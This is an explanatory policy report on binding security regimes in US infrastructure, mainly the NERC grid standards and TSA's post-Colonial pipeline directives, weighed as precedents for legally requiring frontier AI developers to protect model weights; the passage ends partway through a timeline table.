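# Mandatory security standards in US infrastructure sectors as models for AI developers

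## Voluntary and binding security rules in US infrastructure, and what AI developers must protect

In US law, critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would harm the whole country, such as power lines, pipelines, water systems, banks and telephone networks. Private companies own much of it, and most of them have no enforceable federal duty to secure their computers. Agencies publish good practices, but companies can ignore them without breaking the law. Published advice of this kind, or a pledge that carries no legal penalty, is called a voluntary framework. A few industries have binding mandates, which are security requirements that a public authority can enforce by fining a company or withdrawing its permission to operate.

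Federal security policy has so far been mostly voluntary for frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Their most valuable asset is the model weights, a file of numbers that lets anyone who copies it run the model. People who want to bind these companies by law tend to look to infrastructure for precedents. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, looks for them in seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors.

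### The sector list

The legal definition of critical infrastructure comes from a statute Congress passed in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents sort these assets into sectors. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) lists the current 16 sectors and names a lead agency for each.

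The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads eight sectors alone: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. It shares two more, government facilities with the General Services Administration and transport with the Department of Transportation. The Department of Defense leads the defence industrial base, the Department of Energy leads energy, the Treasury leads financial services, the Department of Health and Human Services leads health care, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads water. The Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services jointly lead food and agriculture. DHS does much of its sector work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018.

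A lead agency assesses risks, offers technical help, passes on intelligence and chairs meetings with industry. Its lead role gives it no power to issue orders, and a different agency often holds that power. For instance, DHS leads the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors. The Department of Energy leads on oil and gas, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, issues security orders to pipeline operators.

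### Why the default is voluntary

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the voluntary model to a directive President Clinton issued in 1998. Under that model, owners assess and reduce the risk to their own assets, while the government provides information and incentives. The reasoning is partly practical, since owners know their systems better than officials do, and an agency that wants early notice of an intrusion has to ask companies for information that could get them fined or hurt their reputation.

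The voluntary model is weak because an owner bears only part of the loss when its systems fail. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened the state's whole gas distribution system. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating, and carmakers stopped production. The utility lost equipment and business, but others also lost a good deal, and the utility had no financial reason of its own to spend money protecting them. Economists call such costs to others externalities, and they are the standard argument for a mandate.

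Most of the voluntary advice is in two documents, neither of which imposes penalties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, after an executive order from President Obama. The 2024 version groups security work under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and describes outcomes under each, leaving a company to decide how far to go. CISA's Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, first published in 2022, are shorter and more concrete. They set out a minimum set of basic practices, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

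Voluntary guidelines can become legally binding when another authority adopts them. During the pandemic, CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential and regarded them as advisory, but some states wrote them into their own closure orders. A president can instruct agencies by memorandum, but a duty on a private company needs a statute or a contract behind it. The White House's 2024 memorandum calls the enforcement of minimum security requirements a "primary responsibility" of the federal government, but it also directs agencies to report where they lack the power to enforce any and to draft a request to Congress.

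Even the voluntary side has become unsettled. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal arrangement that had let companies and officials talk privately since 2006. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported in July that the department had proposed a replacement.

### The exceptions

| Industry | Legal basis of the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric grid | Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
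| Pipelines | Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 | TSA |
| Nuclear plants | Atomic Energy Act of 1954, through licences and a 2009 rule on computer security | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Chemical plants, until July 2023 | A clause in a 2006 appropriations act, then a 2014 statute | DHS |
| Ports and ships | Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, with a Coast Guard rule on computer security from 2025 | Coast Guard |
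| Defence contractors | Contract clauses under federal procurement rules | Department of Defense |

Banks and hospitals also have binding rules, chiefly to protect customer and patient data. In 2022, Congress told CISA to require companies across all the sectors to report serious cyber incidents. The law does not set standards for defending against attacks, and in February 2026 DHS was still gathering comments on the rule that would put it into effect.

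The legal basis for security rules differs across sectors. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, and the regulator can revoke it. A defence contractor accepts security duties as a condition of its contracts and can avoid them by giving up the work. The chemical rules lapsed when their statute expired, after the Senate did not take up an extension that the House had passed by 409 votes to 1. CISA's chemical inspectors could then visit only the plants that invited them.

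### Three legal forms

A private company can come under a binding duty in several ways, three of which were used for the electric grid, pipelines and the failed attempt to regulate water systems.

A statute is an act of Congress that usually names an agency and a goal and leaves the detail to rules. The agency makes these rules by notice and comment, publishing a proposal, taking comments from anyone, and issuing a final rule with its reasons. The process often takes years. Both the rule and the statute are hard to undo, because a later administration has to go through the same steps to repeal the rule and needs Congress to repeal the statute.

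An agency can issue an emergency directive without first taking public comment, but only where Congress has already given it that power, as it did for TSA in 2001. If TSA judges that transport security requires immediate action, it can order companies to act at once, though a federal oversight board must ratify the order for it to last beyond 90 days. TSA used this power on pipelines after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. CISA also issues binding directives, but they bind only federal agencies, not companies.

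An agency uses an interpretive memorandum to state what it believes existing law already requires. The memorandum needs no comment period because, in theory, it creates no new requirements. However, a court may find that the existing law does not support the duty, or that the memorandum is a new rule issued without the required steps. EPA issued one for water systems in 2023 and withdrew it within the year.

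Both of the quicker forms get their legal force from an older statute, so they could apply to an AI developer only if an existing statute already covers the company and can plausibly support a security duty.

### What AI developers have to protect

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but copying one costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A thief would still need specialised chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

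Infrastructure policy has mostly focused on preventing service outages. When an attacker shuts down a pipeline, everyone notices, and the operator can repair the system and restore service. The theft of a model's weights can go unnoticed, because the developer still has its own copy and its service runs as before. After a theft, the developer cannot revoke the stolen copy, monitor its use, or stop the thief from removing the model's safeguards with a little further training.

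The Congressional Research Service distinguishes two approaches to protecting infrastructure: hardening particular assets, and making the whole system resilient so that losing any one asset matters less. Redundancy, such as spare electrical transformers and backup control rooms, is one of the main tools of infrastructure policy and serves the second approach. Spare copies of an AI model's weights also keep a service running through an outage, but each copy is another place from which the weights can be stolen. Only hardening and limiting the number of copies help much against theft.

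The legal definition has the same emphasis. Its test is "incapacity or destruction", and a developer whose weights have leaked has suffered neither. The government could still argue that the consequences meet the spirit of the test, since a hostile state with a stolen model might do debilitating harm. But Congress wrote that language in 2001 with bombs and sabotage in mind, so it fits poorly with a duty to prevent theft. The table above includes closer precedents. Nuclear rules guard against the theft of material as well as sabotage, the chemical rules covered the theft of substances that could become weapons, and defence contractors must keep sensitive information secret. The grid has the most developed binding rules, but they protect continuity of supply.

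How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, catalogues 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and sets out five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker its defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
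| SL2 | Professionals who take an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

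Attackers' budgets grow a millionfold from the least capable tier to the most capable, so a law that required only "reasonable security" would leave unclear which attackers developers must defend against. Nevo and colleagues thought that defence against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of governing AI security and gave only one a high mark for security: government-enforced standards under new legislation. They thought this option was best able to require defences against states, but it scored worst on the burden on industry. They also took seriously the concern that strict requirements could shut out small firms and slow American developers relative to foreign ones.

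### Where AI developers stand in December 2026

AI developers are not a designated critical infrastructure sector. The Congressional Research Service counted the same 16 sectors in March 2026, and in August CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* described a campaign that had not yet succeeded. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky published on 3 December 2026, treats AI as a technology that the existing sectors increasingly depend on and finds few guardrails around it.

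CISA has resisted the idea. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, its acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as something that infrastructure produces, but calls the data centres and communications networks behind it "probably critical". Andersen also wants to focus less on labelling whole industries and more on identifying the systems that adversaries are most likely to attack. Under that approach, a developer's weight storage might qualify as critical infrastructure even if the AI industry never did.

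An AI developer might also claim a place in the information technology sector, which already includes software developers. It would gain access to federal help without having to meet any security standard. Much the same would be true if AI had its own sector. The president could create one, and Congress has required DHS to review the list of sectors and recommend changes (DHS 2023). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to create an AI sector so that AI has a lead agency and its own security standards. ARI separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, which would be unnecessary if creating a sector conferred that power.

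Some proposals for federal security rules aim to prevent outages rather than theft. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with federal baselines for physical and computer security, because an attack on them could disrupt other systems. Such baselines might also make theft harder, but they would not necessarily cover the developer's own staff and offices, or the laptops its researchers use.

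The administration's most recent step continued the voluntary approach. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for deploying advanced models, according to a note from the law firm Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

### Five questions for any regime

Mitch and colleagues found four elements in the regimes they studied: an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Regimes with a weak element had more security gaps. The event that made a duty politically possible and the source of its funding also matter to anyone designing one for AI developers.

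1. **What legal power does it rest on?** The answer settles which companies the duty covers and how easily a court or a later administration can remove it.
2. **What prompted it?** Some regimes followed a disaster and others a slow accumulation of warnings. AI developers may have to be bound, if at all, before any public catastrophe.
3. **Who writes the rule?** An agency can write it, or the industry can write it for an agency to approve. Industry authors know the systems, and they also have to live with the result.
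4. **Who checks?** Inspectors, outside auditors and the company itself are all possible, and so are penalties from a warning letter to the loss of a licence. A rule that nobody checks is close to advice.
5. **Who pays?** A regulated utility can ask its regulator for cost recovery, meaning permission to charge customers for a prudent expense. An AI developer has no such regulator, and must find the money in its revenue or from its investors.

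## Passing a statute that makes industry standards binding: the power grid

The power grid's security rules are binding because of a 2005 statute, but, unusually, the industry still writes them. Utilities had written reliability standards for themselves for decades before Congress made such standards enforceable. FERC, the federal energy regulator, supervises the process but cannot write a standard itself.

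### From peer pressure to law

Neighbouring utilities connect their lines to share power, but those connections also let a failure in one company's territory spread to the next. In 1962 utilities began writing voluntary joint operating guides. On 9 November 1965 a blackout hit 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to NERC, a reliability bill was before Congress in 1967, but the lasting result was an industry council. In 1968, after recommendations from the then federal power regulator, utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council, the forerunner of today's NERC.

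The council, NERC, could not punish anyone. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, describe a system that ran entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Few people dispute this, though both are lawyers at FERC and their account of later disputes between the regulator and the industry probably leans towards the regulator. During the 1990s federal law forced the owners of transmission lines to open them to other companies, and by the end of the decade utilities were following NERC's standards inconsistently, according to Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout*.

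NERC's own leadership concluded that the voluntary model no longer worked. In 1997 a panel that NERC had appointed recommended a new body that could set and enforce mandatory standards under federal oversight. A Department of Energy task force largely agreed. Both groups borrowed the design from the American stock exchanges, which discipline their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

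By February 1999 NERC had agreed on the text of a proposed law with a coalition that included investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, large industrial customers and Enron. Members of Congress put the text into several larger bills to restructure the electricity industry, none of which passed. A separate House bill in the 2001–2003 Congress, the *National Electricity Reliability Act*, proposed a new section 215 of the Federal Power Act, and it failed too.

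On 14 August 2003, heavily loaded power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. The resulting blackout cut off more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to it. This finding probably mattered as much as the size of the outage, because opponents of regulation could not easily argue, as they can after most disasters, that no rule would have helped. Rules addressing the cause already existed, and companies had broken them without any penalty. In August 2005 Congress enacted section 215 in almost exactly the words that NERC's coalition had agreed on.

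### What section 215 does

Under section 215, all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system must comply with the reliability standards that FERC has approved. The bulk-power system means the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it stable. It excludes local distribution lines, and section 215 does not apply to Alaska or Hawaii. FERC has never precisely defined "user", and the category may be broad. For example, NERC is now preparing standards for large computing loads such as data centres, according to an order from FERC (2026).

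The section, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards. That organisation must be independent of the companies it regulates but give them fair representation, and it must draft its standards through an open process. Charges on electricity users fund it. Congress specified that it is not a government agency. FERC gave the role to NERC in 2006.

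FERC can approve a standard that it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest, giving "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. It must send back any standard it disapproves, and it can order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter". This reverses the usual roles in notice and comment, since the industry drafts the rule and the agency comments on it, with a veto.

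Congress also included "cybersecurity protection" in the definition of a reliability standard, so the statute clearly covers hacking. The law was a response to a blackout caused partly by overgrown trees, not to a cyberattack. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident is narrower. It covers acts that disrupt, or attempt to disrupt, the devices and networks that keep the system running, but it does not clearly cover an intruder who only copies files. Anyone borrowing the text for AI developers would have to broaden that definition to cover such theft.

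### How a standard gets written

The procedure has six steps.

1. Someone proposes a project. Anyone with a legitimate interest in the reliability of the grid can take part, and FERC can force the issue by ordering a standard.
2. A drafting team, made up largely of specialists on loan from the industry, writes the text. NERC posts it for public comment.
3. The registered voters, most of them from the industry, hold a ballot. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority, and the team revises and tries again if it fails.
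4. NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
5. FERC approves it or sends it back, often after taking public comments of its own.
6. Companies get a period in which to prepare. NERC proposes the length of this period along with the standard.

FERC uses its limited powers aggressively. It often approves a standard and, in the same order, tells NERC to improve it, so that an imperfect rule binds companies while the drafters fix it. In 2007 it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards and ordered changes to 56 of them. A year later it approved the first cybersecurity standards with 106 directives to change them. By March 2016 it had issued 819 such directives. FERC rarely rejects a proposal outright. First and Faugust count seven rejections in almost twenty years, four of which concerned interpretations or definitions of terms.

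The arrangement nearly broke down in 2010. NERC had told FERC in 2007 that it could write most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but they took 21.7 months on average. FERC also found that members had used their ballots to hold up a change FERC had ordered. It told NERC to amend its rules so that a vote could no longer block a federal order. Industry groups protested that FERC was starting to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC had to respond to its orders but could decide how.

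NERC then gave its board a way around a deadlocked vote. The board can call a technical conference and hold a new ballot with a 60 per cent threshold, or it can have a compliant draft prepared without waiting for consensus. It first used this rule in 2024, after members had several times voted down a standard on how wind and solar plants should behave during disturbances. Members passed the standard after a conference and some redrafting. Since 2023 the board has also been able to step in without a FERC order, in extraordinary circumstances, when the normal process fails to produce a standard.

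### What the security standards cover

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the security rules among its reliability rules. They grew out of a voluntary 2003 cybersecurity standard, which NERC turned into a formal set of standards and filed with FERC in August 2006.

A company first has to list the computer systems that its part of the grid depends on and grade each one by the harm its misuse could do. High-impact systems are those in the main control centres, where operators run the grid across a whole region. Medium-impact systems include those at smaller control centres and at important substations and power plants. Almost everything else on the bulk system counts as low impact. One utility can have systems in all three grades. High-impact systems face the strictest requirements, although FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for low-impact systems in March.

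| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Grading systems by impact |
| CIP-003 | Security policies, responsible managers, and controls for low-impact systems |
| CIP-004 | Staff training, background checks and access rights |
| CIP-005 | The network perimeter and remote access |
| CIP-006 | Physical access to systems |
| CIP-007 | Technical upkeep, such as passwords, logs and software patches |
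| CIP-008 and CIP-009 | Incident response and recovery |
| CIP-010 | Changes to system settings and checks for weaknesses |
| CIP-011 | Protecting information about the systems |
| CIP-012 | Data links between control centres |
| CIP-013 | Risks from suppliers |
| CIP-014 | Physical attacks on key substations |
| CIP-015 | Monitoring inside the network perimeter |

Much of this would be useful to a company guarding model weights. Background checks, access rights and supplier controls protect against theft as well as sabotage. Grading by impact would also be useful, since a developer could set stricter rules for the systems that store its newest model than for its public website. But the grades measure harm to the operation of the grid, and even CIP-011, the closest to a secrecy rule, is meant to keep attackers from learning how to cause an outage.

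### CIP-015, from order to compliance

The older CIP standards concentrate on the perimeter, the boundary between a protected network and everything outside it. An intruder who gets past the perimeter, or an employee or supplier who already has access, can move from machine to machine with little chance of detection. Internal network security monitoring records the traffic between machines inside the perimeter, determines what is normal, and flags anything unusual. CIP-015 requires companies to do this monitoring, keep the data on suspicious activity, and protect that data from attackers who want to delete it.

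Many of the dates in the table come from FERC's order approving the first version, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). The two earliest drafting steps come from Industrial Defender's *FERC and NERC Strengthen CIP Standards*. The dates for the second version come from *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator, and *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* by Dragos, a company that sells monitoring tools.

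| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | FERC proposes to order a standard |
| 19 January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write one |
| December 2023 | NERC releases a first draft |
| 24 June 2024 | NERC files CIP-015-1 with FERC |
| 19 September 2024 | FERC proposes to approve it and asks for comments |
| 26 June 2025 | FERC approves it and orders an extension |
| 5 March 2026 | The final ballot on the extended version, CIP-015-2, closes |
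| 1 July 2026 | NERC files CIP-015-2 |
| 10 August 2026 | FERC approves CIP-015-2 |
| 1 October 2028 | Control centres must comply with CIP-015-1 |
| October 2029 to October 2031 | CIP-015-2 takes effect in stages |

The process takes about 68 months from FERC's order to the first day on which any company must comply. NERC spent 17 of them drafting and voting, FERC's review took another 12, and the remaining 39 are preparation time. More than half of the delay therefore comes after the text is agreed, although people who complain about the slowness of the grid model usually mean the committee work. The industry influenced the preparation period too, because NERC proposed the schedule, as Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* notes. Some of the wait seems justified, since substations are scattered over wide areas and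 installing sensors in them may require planned outages.

The standard needed a second version because FERC's 2023 order required monitoring across the "CIP-networked environment" without defining the term. NERC took it to mean the area inside the perimeter, but FERC had also meant certain systems outside it, such as the servers that check passwords and door badges. The gap mattered because an attacker who controls a password server can enter the protected network looking like a trusted user. An agency that could write its own rules might have corrected the text in its June 2025 order, but FERC had to approve the narrower version and tell NERC to draft another. The second round was much quicker, at about 13 months from order to approval, but the last sites will not have to comply until October 2031, more than eight years after the original order.

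Meanwhile, Dragos reports that a hacking group it calls VOLTZITE has persistent access to American electricity and telecommunications networks and has been collecting data on the layout of the grid. Dragos also found adequate network monitoring in only 46 per cent of the industrial sites it assessed. It has a commercial interest in this figure, and its customers may not be typical, but if the true share is anywhere near that, a large part of the industry lacks the monitoring that FERC judged necessary in 2023.

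CIP-015 does not appear to be unusually slow. In March 2026 FERC approved eleven revised CIP standards that let utilities make fuller use of virtualisation, which allows one physical machine to run several simulated computers. NERC had asked for approval in July 2024, and the standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC's project number, 2016-02, suggests that work began in 2016. Businesses in other sectors had long used virtualisation routinely.

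### Audits, self-reports and penalties

NERC delegates most of the checking to six regional bodies. For years they oversaw roughly 1,400 companies, but the number has recently risen above 1,800 as NERC has registered more wind and solar operators. The regional bodies audit companies, make spot checks, and take reports from companies that have found their own violations. In the early years, auditors tested every company against the same standards regardless of size. NERC has since focused more effort where the risk is greater.

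Auditors mostly examine records. CIP compliance "has always been about evidence", writes Swidey, who sells decision-making software to regulated businesses. He says utilities must be able to document access authorisations, configuration changes and vulnerability assessments, among other things. CIP-015 requires companies to keep proof of compliance for at least three years, though good records may not mean good security.

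When a regional body finds a violation, the company is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect no sooner than the 31st day after filing. FERC can review, change or cancel the penalty, and it can also punish a company directly. First and Faugust say there have been no more than about ten contested cases, and companies settle nearly all the others.

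The legal maximum penalty in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day. NERC's guidelines, last updated in 2021, set a maximum of $1,291,894. Actual penalties are far below what these figures allow. The largest known penalty for CIP violations is the $10 million that Duke Energy agreed to pay in January 2019, more than three times the previous record, as reported in E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*. The case covered 127 violations between 2015 and 2018, an average of about $79,000 each. At the top rate in NERC's guidelines, a single violation lasting eight days would cost more than the entire settlement. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay a larger reliability penalty, $25 million, after a 2008 blackout, but that case did not concern security.

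Regulators withheld Duke's name, saying the company was still repairing its defences and publicity might help an attacker, but journalists identified it anyway. Duke had reported most of the violations itself, according to CIO Dive, and the causes included weak management oversight and poor training. Companies have some reason to report violations, because section 215 requires penalties to take account of their efforts to fix them.

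However, companies can self-report only the problems they notice. Pacific Gas & Electric received the previous record penalty, $2.7 million, for leaving sensitive diagrams of its grid exposed on the public internet for ten weeks in 2016. It learned of the exposure only from a friendly hacker. This is the grid case that most resembles a leak of model weights, because the company's service never faltered and none of its own checks raised an alarm.

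### The 100-series

In 2026 NERC began working on a second, parallel set of CIP standards. Each existing standard would get a counterpart in a new "100-series", and a company could choose which of the two to follow for each of its systems. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this potentially the most consequential development in grid cybersecurity compliance in years.

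The existing standards assume that a utility owns and controls the machines its critical systems run on. That was reasonable in 2006, but it fits badly with cloud computing, where another company owns the hardware and keeps it in a building that the utility's staff may never enter. If the utility cannot say which room its server is in, it will have trouble following a rule about locking that room, and an auditor will have trouble checking that it did. The cloud company may secure the room well, but the legal duty falls on the utility.

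The 100-series would define the results a utility must achieve, such as limiting access to people who need it, and let the utility choose its controls. NERC also plans a separate standard on how a utility and its cloud supplier divide responsibility. Under NERC's charter for the project, a *Standard Authorization Request* (2024), utilities could use the cloud but would not have to, and the drafters are to consider what role outside certification of suppliers should play.

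Morgan Lewis points out several drawbacks. Many utilities run both old and new equipment and could end up with two compliance systems. Looser wording also leaves more room for dispute with an auditor over whether a result has been achieved. And the cloud supplier would hold much of the proof, so a utility would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep it and hand it over. The industry has responded largely favourably but has asked for more detail. NERC has informally posted draft text for four of the standards, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series*, and aims to finish by the end of 2027. At the pace of CIP-015, companies might not have to comply until the 2030s, although a standard that gives them more freedom could well move faster.

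NERC chose to write a new set of standards alongside the old one. One aim of the project, according to slides from WECC, the regional body for the western grid, is to keep the effect on existing standards small. Over nearly twenty years, utilities have built so many procedures around the old text that rewriting it would be disruptive. A binding rule for AI developers would run into the cloud problem much sooner, since many of them train and run their models on cloud companies' machines.

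### Should regulated firms write the rules?

Critics of the grid model mainly object that companies write the rules they must follow, and that they write them slowly. As early as 2006, FERC warned NERC that a standard must not settle on the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. Drafting teams are tempted to do this because the voting rules require them to get support from two-thirds of the people who will bear the cost.

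The worst example concerns cold weather. After a winter storm disrupted power in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a standard requiring power plants to prepare for freezing conditions. It dropped the project after a steering committee ranked extreme weather as a low priority and judged voluntary guidelines sufficient. More cold-weather failures followed in 2014 and 2018, and in 2019 about a third of the generating companies that officials surveyed still had no winter provisions. In February 2021 a storm in Texas and neighbouring states led to the largest controlled power cut in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC filed its first cold-weather standards that June. First and Faugust call the abandoned project one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. They say less about their own agency, FERC, which shares responsibility because it had the power to order a standard throughout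 that decade.

Defenders of the model reply that the people who run the equipment know things that a regulator does not. In the dispute over wind and solar plants, for example, members kept voting the standard down because they disagreed about exceptions for existing plants whose hardware would be prohibitively expensive to bring into compliance. The votes delayed the standard, but they forced the drafters to deal with a problem that could otherwise have surfaced only after the rule took effect.

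The other half of the reply is that companies accept rules they helped to write, and CIP-015 gives this some support. Trade associations opposed the extension to password and badge systems, citing shortages of money and trained staff and the risk that analysts would be overwhelmed by false alarms. They wanted a feasibility study first, but FERC ordered the extension anyway. Once the industry's drafters had worked out the details, 87 per cent of the vote in the final ballot was in favour. The drafters had also added a category that FERC had not asked for, the shared platforms that run virtual machines, which suggests that companies do not always write the weakest rule they can.

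This evidence is limited because members voted knowing that FERC had already ordered the extension and that a no vote would probably only delay it. They may have accepted it as much because of the federal order as because the industry wrote the rules. This approach seems to produce decent rules when FERC pushes for them, but it can fail badly when FERC does not, as it did over winter weather. The slowness of the process looks like the more serious objection for AI. A utility's control equipment can stay in service for decades, so a standard that needs five or six years to take effect still applies to much the same machines, whereas a leading AI model can be out of date within a year.

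### What this route needed

When Congress passed the 2005 law, it could build on an existing system of grid standards. NERC had been writing standards since the 1960s, already had a voluntary one on cybersecurity, and had committees of engineers who were used to drafting together. This allowed FERC to approve the first 83 binding standards within about eighteen months of the law's passage. But FERC had to create a reliability office, because until then it had mostly regulated energy markets.

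The industry also wanted the law. One careless utility can black out its neighbours, so careful companies had an interest in a rule that would bind the careless ones. Competition had strengthened this interest, since a company that spent money on reliability could lose business to one that did not. Concern about one another's failures probably explains why the utilities' trade associations spent years lobbying for enforceable penalties against their own members.

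Money was less of an obstacle than it might have been. The statute let NERC fund its budget through charges on electricity users. Those charges did not cover utilities' own compliance costs, but regulated utilities could ask their regulators for permission to recover those costs.

Finally, passing the statute took a disaster with a clear lesson. The coalition's text was ready in February 1999, but Congress did not pass it for more than six years. It became law only after a blackout cut power to 50 million people and investigators identified the standards that utilities had violated.

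## Issuing emergency orders under an existing power: pipelines after Colonial

Pipeline companies came under binding cybersecurity rules about three weeks after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Congress did not have to pass a new law because TSA, best known for screening airline passengers, already had the power to issue emergency orders, called security directives. TSA has renewed those orders repeatedly since 2021, and by the summer of 2026 it still had not replaced them with a permanent rule.

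### A week without fuel

In early May 2021 DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of pipeline that carried petrol and other refined fuels to the East Coast, according to TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024). The ransomware had hit the company's office computers. The pumps still worked, but Colonial shut the pipeline because it could not be confident that the infection would stay out of its operational technology, the computers that control pumps and valves.

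The federal government declared a regional emergency. Cars queued at petrol stations along the East Coast, and news agencies showed people filling bags with fuel.

Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, pipeline operators had only voluntary security guidelines to follow. TSA had been responsible for security in every mode of transport since 2001, and in 2007 Congress told it to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and inspect their critical facilities. The 2007 law also authorised TSA to regulate pipeline security, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. TSA preferred to keep its guidelines voluntary, despite repeated calls for mandatory standards like those for the electric grid.

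The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that TSA did not track which companies followed the guidelines. The agency's main source of information was a programme of voluntary visits that began in 2003. According to a filing by TSA (2026), officials on these visits work through 150 questions about a company's security planning and complete about 21 reviews a year. At that rate, they would need almost five years to review each of the 100 largest operators once.

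### The power TSA used

TSA's emergency power is at 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), in the 2001 law that created the agency. If TSA's Administrator determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security", the Administrator can issue it without notice and comment, the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security, or the cost-benefit analysis that executive orders would normally require.

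The Transportation Security Oversight Board must ratify a directive for it to last beyond 90 days. The Board consists of the Secretaries of Homeland Security, Transportation, Defense and the Treasury, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, or their designees, along with a representative of the National Security Council. Ratified pipeline directives have generally run for a year, and a 2016 statute requires TSA to review its directives annually.

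The board is a fairly weak check. Its members all belong to the same administration as the Administrator, and its chair is the Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees TSA. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten pipeline directives issued between 2021 and 2024, and the board ratified every one. It took 37 days to ratify the first and 27 to 30 days to ratify each of the others. In 2024 it let TSA extend the two current directives past their expiry dates without another vote, provided that TSA changed only the date, documented why the extension was needed and notified the board. A company that objects can ask a federal appeals court to review a directive, but it normally has to comply in the meantime.

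### Two directives

TSA issued the first directive on 27 May 2021, and it took effect the next day. It required each company to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and assess its weaknesses and plan how to fix them. These duties mostly gave the government information it had lacked before the attack.

The second directive followed on 19 July and took effect a week later. TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021) described the directive's requirements as urgently needed protections. Companies had to take specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, prepare a recovery plan and review the design of their networks. Many of these requirements were prescriptive, meaning TSA named the controls a company had to use.

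The directives apply only to operators TSA has notified that they are critical. These are about 100 of the country's more than 2,200 pipeline operators. TSA chose them mainly by the volume they carry, and they move 85 per cent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids. TSA could therefore send the orders directly to these companies and deal with each one individually.

Most of the dates below come from DHS's list. The date of the advance notice comes from Coyle, who writes a blog on security regulation.

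| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early May 2021 | DarkSide attacks Colonial Pipeline |
| 27 May 2021 | TSA issues the first directive |
| 19 July 2021 | TSA issues the second directive |
| December 2021 | TSA amends both |
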